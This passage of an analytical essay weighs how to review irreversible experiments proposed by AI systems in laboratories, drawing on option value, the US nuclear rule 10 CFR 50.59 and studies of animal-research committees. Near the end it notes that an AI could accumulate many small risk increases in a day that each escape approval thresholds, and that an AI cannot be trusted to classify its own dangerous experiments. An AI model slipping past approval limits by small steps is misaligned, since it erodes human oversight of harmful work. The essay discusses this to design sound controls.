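The last figure is 0.25 × $20,000 + 0.75 × $5,500. Someone who compared only the two tests would use the existing one today because it has the higher expected value. But the information raises the value of waiting from $5,500 to $9,125. The $3,625 increase is the option value, and it far exceeds the $500 cost of the delay.

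The argument holds only when a choice is irreversible, there is uncertainty, and waiting offers a chance to learn. If the laboratory had plenty of the sample, it could run the existing test now and the new one later. If nobody was working on the new method, waiting would only lose $500. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) describes a similar result for business investment by the economists Dixit and Pindyck. Their result also depends on waiting to resolve the uncertainty.

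Option value is therefore a poor argument for a weekly board. Usually nobody learns anything about a proposal while it waits in a queue. The wait has option value only if somebody uses it to run a simulation, test a substitute or get the results of a related experiment, and even then the board's delay adds nothing if the laboratory could learn the same things without a board.

Acting on a small scale may also be a better way to learn than waiting. Many simple models allow only two choices, to develop all the land or none of it. *Information and the concept of option value* also considers partial development and finds that some of its conclusions then need modification. A laboratory can often take a similar partial step by using a tenth of a sample and keeping the rest.

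### Making part of the loss recoverable

Suppose the laboratory with the $100,000 sample divides it into ten equal parts, runs the protocol on one, and checks the result before using the others. If the fault is visible in the first part, a faulty protocol now destroys $10,000 worth of material instead of $100,000. This has the same effect as raising r from zero to 90%. The $500 review would then save only $60, so the laboratory would no longer need it.

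Other safeguards work in similar ways, and each has gaps.

| Safeguard | How it helps | What it may not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the sample | A mistake uses up only one part | Samples too small to divide, and faults that appear late |
| Working at small scale | Less heat, toxin or material is present | Hazards that appear only at full scale |
| Harmless substitutes | Robots practise on coloured water, or people use a harmless strain | Hazards specific to the real material |
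| Containment | A sealed cabinet holds spills and organisms | Leaks, and damage inside the cabinet |
| Interlocks | A heater can't start unless the coolant is flowing | Dangerous conditions nobody foresaw |
| Stop conditions | The run ends when a reading passes a limit | Harm that comes too fast or gives no warning |

A small trial can also be misleading. A reaction in one millilitre releases a thousandth as much heat as the same reaction in a litre, but a vessel of the same shape has ten times as much surface area per unit of volume, so heat escapes more easily. A reaction that stays cool in the small vessel may therefore run out of control in the large one.

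Substitutes can fail for the opposite reason, that they differ from the real thing. Rice uses Gelsinger and the TGN1412 volunteers as examples of harm that earlier animal tests didn't prevent. He opposes using animals to predict human reactions, so he emphasises the failures. But these two cases are enough to show that a reassuring animal test can't rule out harm to people.

Running an experiment in stages limits how many people it can hurt. If a trial with six volunteers treats one and waits before treating the next, a reaction that causes permanent injury could harm one person instead of six. Because that injury can't be undone, the first dose needs a check beforehand, even if later doses can rely on what happened to the first volunteer.

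Containment and interlocks mainly reduce the chance of harm, while splitting and small scale reduce its size. Suppose an experiment uses an organism that could spread, and containment cuts the chance of an escape from 2% to 0.002%. With the reviewer from the earlier example, a $500 review would still be worthwhile if an escape cost more than about $83 million, which a disease outbreak easily could. Good containment therefore doesn't remove the need for approval when the worst outcome is bad enough.

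### The US nuclear rule for changes and experiments

Operators of US nuclear power stations can run some experiments without asking their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule 10 CFR 50.59 allows this (current text in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*). It relies on each plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents it might have and the evidence that its equipment would cope with those accidents.

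The rule counts an activity as a new test or experiment if someone uses equipment outside the limits described in that report, or in a way that is inconsistent with its analysis. The operator must then answer eight questions, and if any answer is yes, the operator needs a licence amendment from the NRC before starting.

| Would the proposal... | Threshold |
|---|---|
| make an accident already analysed more frequent? | More than a minimal increase |
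| make safety equipment more likely to malfunction? | More than a minimal increase |
| make the consequences of such an accident worse? | More than a minimal increase |
| make the consequences of such a malfunction worse? | More than a minimal increase |
| create the possibility of a new type of accident? | No minimal allowance |
| create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result? | No minimal allowance |
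| affect a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material? | Exceeding or altering the limit |
| depart from the approved method of safety analysis? | Any departure, as the rule defines it |

The operator also needs a licence amendment if the proposal would change the licence's technical specifications. NRC guidance divides the process into deciding whether the rule applies, screening the proposal, and then evaluating it.

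The first four questions concern the chance of harm and its size, as the approval rule does. The fifth and sixth cover accidents that nobody has analysed, so they are the most relevant to new experiments. The eighth prevents an operator from making a proposal look safer by switching to a more favourable calculation. The operator can adjust parts of its existing method if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious, but it can switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the intended use. A laboratory could treat changes to its checking software the same way. A rule like this would have required a new approval when a researcher in the Toronto campaign raised the approved number of measurements from 20 to 30.

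If none of the eight answers is "yes", the operator can go ahead but must write down why. It must keep its records of experiments for five years and, at least every two years, send the NRC a report that summarises each evaluation. Outsiders therefore set the thresholds in advance and can examine the reasoning later, while people at the plant make most of the decisions.

#### Small increases that add up

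The NRC adopted the present criteria in 1999. Before then, according to NRC (1999), operators generally needed approval for anything that involved an "unreviewed safety question". A guideline on the NRC's website describes the older rule as too restrictive. Operators prepared long submissions for insignificant changes and withdrew some beneficial ones after realising they would need an amendment. An improvement abandoned because of the approval rule is as much a loss as one wrongly rejected.

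Allowing minimal increases solves this problem, but someone then has to decide what counts as minimal. NRC staff treated an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory limit. Each kind of accident also had its own guideline value, which could set a lower cap on the increase. Staff and industry agreed on the 10% figure, but advisers to the NRC objected that nobody had properly justified it.

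Suppose a plant calculates a radiation dose of 5 units from an accident, and the limit is 25. The first change could add 2 units. The rule treats the safety report as already including earlier changes, so the second evaluation would start from 7, and that change could add 1.8. After ten such changes the dose would be about 18, more than three times the original, and none of them would have needed approval because of the dose unless the guideline value was lower than that.

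An AI system could make ten such steps in a day. A laboratory that copied the rule would need to limit both the increase from each experiment and the total increase since a person last approved the campaign.

The nuclear rule also depends on having a thorough safety report to compare each proposal with. A chemistry laboratory that searches for new reactions has no comparable report, and many of its experiments could create a new type of accident, so most of its proposals would go to an outside approver under the criteria. The criteria would be more useful in a laboratory that varies the amounts of 40 known ingredients, once somebody has analysed the dangerous combinations.

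### How US animal-research committees handle changes

Most US institutions that use animals in research need approval from an Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC). The committee approves a protocol, which sets out the procedures, the type and number of animals, and the reasons for using them. One approval can cover many experiments, so it resembles campaign approval.

Researchers need further approval for significant changes. According to NIH's *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities*, either the full committee or a designated member can review a change. The committee can also approve policies in advance, such as standard procedures and lists of drugs.

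Some institutions let a veterinarian clear certain changes under such a policy. At SUNY Upstate, a medical university in New York, the veterinarian reports each one at the committee's next meeting and can send any request to a fuller review. The veterinarian can't clear changes that would cause more pain or distress, use a different species, alter the study's objectives or affect staff safety. A change from surgery that the animal doesn't survive to surgery that it does also has to go to other reviewers, because an animal that wakes up can suffer afterwards.

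These routes match the size of the review to the possible harm, much as the nuclear rule does. They also use a specialist who is likely to understand the most relevant risk. It is much less certain whether the committees themselves make good decisions.

### Do animal-research committees agree?

Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, tested whether two committees would reach the same decision on the same protocol. They recruited a random sample of 50 Institutional Animal Care and Use Committees (IACUCs) and asked each for three animal-behaviour protocols it had recently reviewed. Each of the 150 protocols then went to another committee in the sample, which could approve it as written, approve it with conditions, defer the decision until it had more information, or reject it.

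The decisions of the first and second committees were statistically unrelated. In most cases where one committee disapproved a protocol, the other approved it. *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a note in the journal *Animal Welfare*, adds that agreement was no better than chance however severe the procedures were. Reviewers also found at least one serious weakness in 61% of the protocols, which were hard to understand, poorly designed, or unconvincing about the type and number of animals.

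Agreement at chance level means that knowing one committee's decision didn't help to predict the other's. Chance agreement can be well above 50%. If one committee approved 98% of protocols and another approved 80%, they would agree on about 79% even if each chose at random.

#### Objections to the result

The study itself may have made the second committees harsher, since they could be severe without offending a colleague or delaying a real project. Plous and Herzog accepted that these committees were biased towards severity, but found that this didn't fully account for the disagreement. The first committees may also have known more about the researchers and their facilities.

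*Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reports that the first committees approved 98% of their own protocols and rated them much more favourably than outsiders did. The paper's affiliations include PETA, which campaigns against animal experiments, but the figure comes from Plous and Herzog's study. Rice also claims that other committees approved only a small percentage of the protocols. The abstract of Plous and Herzog's study gives no such figure, so this claim needs more support.

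The first committees approved 98% of the 150 protocols, so they turned down at most about three. So few refusals provide very little information about whether two committees would refuse the same protocols, although the distinction between unconditional and conditional approval may have provided more.

The study was also too small to test how well committees recognise rare dangers. Suppose 2% of protocols are dangerous, and each committee independently stops 80% of these and 10% of the others. Such committees would be quite good reviewers, but the correlation between their decisions would be only about 0.1, because most of the protocols they refused would be harmless. With 150 protocols, researchers cannot distinguish a correlation below about 0.16 from chance.

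The result is more informative about ordinary weaknesses. If 61% of the protocols really were weak, and committees stopped 80% of those and 10% of the rest, the correlation would be about 0.47, which Plous and Herzog would almost certainly have detected. The committees therefore seem unlikely to have shared a reliable standard for judging whether research was good enough, but they might still have recognised an obvious danger.

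#### What committees agree on

Varga (2013) reports in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* that individual reviewers in Plous and Herzog's study disagreed about every aspect of the protocols except how much pain the animals would feel, the only aspect for which they had detailed criteria. In an earlier study by Dresser, 32 committees reviewed four invented protocols. They generally agreed on the need to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about whether the research justified using animals.

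Pain may simply be easier to judge than the value of research. Still, the results suggest that written criteria could make reviewers more consistent, and Plous and Herzog recommended more training and a standardised process. But consistent reviewers aren't necessarily accurate, because two committees using the same checklist could both miss a hazard it omits.

A high approval rate is as hard to interpret for committees that review animal experiments as it is for change boards. Some critics say it shows that the committees don't work, while others reply that nobody has established what share they should reject. In Sweden, committees approved the great majority of applications, but 18.1% of those approvals required modifications first. Most of the modifications Varga describes were meant to reduce harm to the animals, a benefit that the rejection rate doesn't capture.

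Later research has done little to settle the matter. Milford and colleagues reviewed 12 studies published between 2012 and 2024, none of which appears to have repeated the test with two committees. Committee members said they checked whether researchers were using an appropriate number of animals, but transcripts and review forms showed they often overlooked this or considered it too narrowly. They also discussed harms more often than benefits. As Varga points out, researchers know almost nothing about how well the committees protect animals, which is the outcome that matters most.

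### Who should check an irreversible experiment

The risk of a permanent loss is a good reason to have someone check an experiment beforehand, but that person need not sit on a distant committee. In the example with the $100,000 sample, a board that stops 30% of harmful experiments saves $600 and costs $500, a net gain of $100. A colleague who stops the same share for $20 gives the laboratory a net gain of $580. The board would have to stop 54% of harmful experiments to match that.

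A larger loss makes a smaller improvement worth paying for. If the sample were worth $10 million, the board would need to stop only about a quarter of a percentage point more than the colleague to justify its extra $480. An expensive committee could then be the better choice, but only if it noticed hazards that a colleague would miss. Noticing a hazard matters more when an experiment cannot be undone, but the committee is no more likely to notice it.

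Plous and Herzog's study can't show whether outsiders make better decisions. The second committees were more distant and more severe, but nobody knows which decisions were right. The home committees were also closer to formal peer review within an institution than to change boards. Hansen and colleagues found that at 21 leading institutions, animal researchers made up an average of 67% of the members and chaired 93% of the committees.

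The argument for outsiders is stronger when the people who benefit from an experiment aren't the ones it could harm. If an escape would cause a $100,000 loss but the laboratory would bear only $10,000 of it, the laboratory will value the board's review at $60 and won't spend $500 on it. Animals and neighbours can't correct that decision themselves. Hansen and colleagues argue similarly for more members from outside animal research.

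Even so, outsiders don't have to read every proposal. They can set limits that take everyone's losses into account, as the NRC does, and let people who know the equipment apply them. Reviewing everything separately can cost a lot for little benefit. Rice cites a Parkinson's disease trial in which local boards' review of the protocol and consent form cost more than $100,000. The boards made no substantive changes to the protocol, and 76% of the changes to the consent form only added an institution's standard language.

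This favours keeping single approval for the few AI-proposed experiments that could cause a serious permanent loss. Suppose 10 of the 960 experiments proposed each day would use a unique sample or involve a dangerous organism. Spending half an hour on each would take one knowledgeable person five hours a day, which is demanding but possible. The AI system shouldn't alone decide which ten these are, because the misunderstanding that made an experiment dangerous could also lead it to classify the experiment as safe. Fixed rules could instead flag any experiment that uses a listed sample or organism.

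The timing of the check also matters. Knight Capital's technician missed a server during installation, after the point when a board would have approved the plan. A laboratory can make a similar mistake by loading the wrong tube. If that tube holds the last of a patient's blood, someone should compare its label with the approved plan just before the robot opens it.
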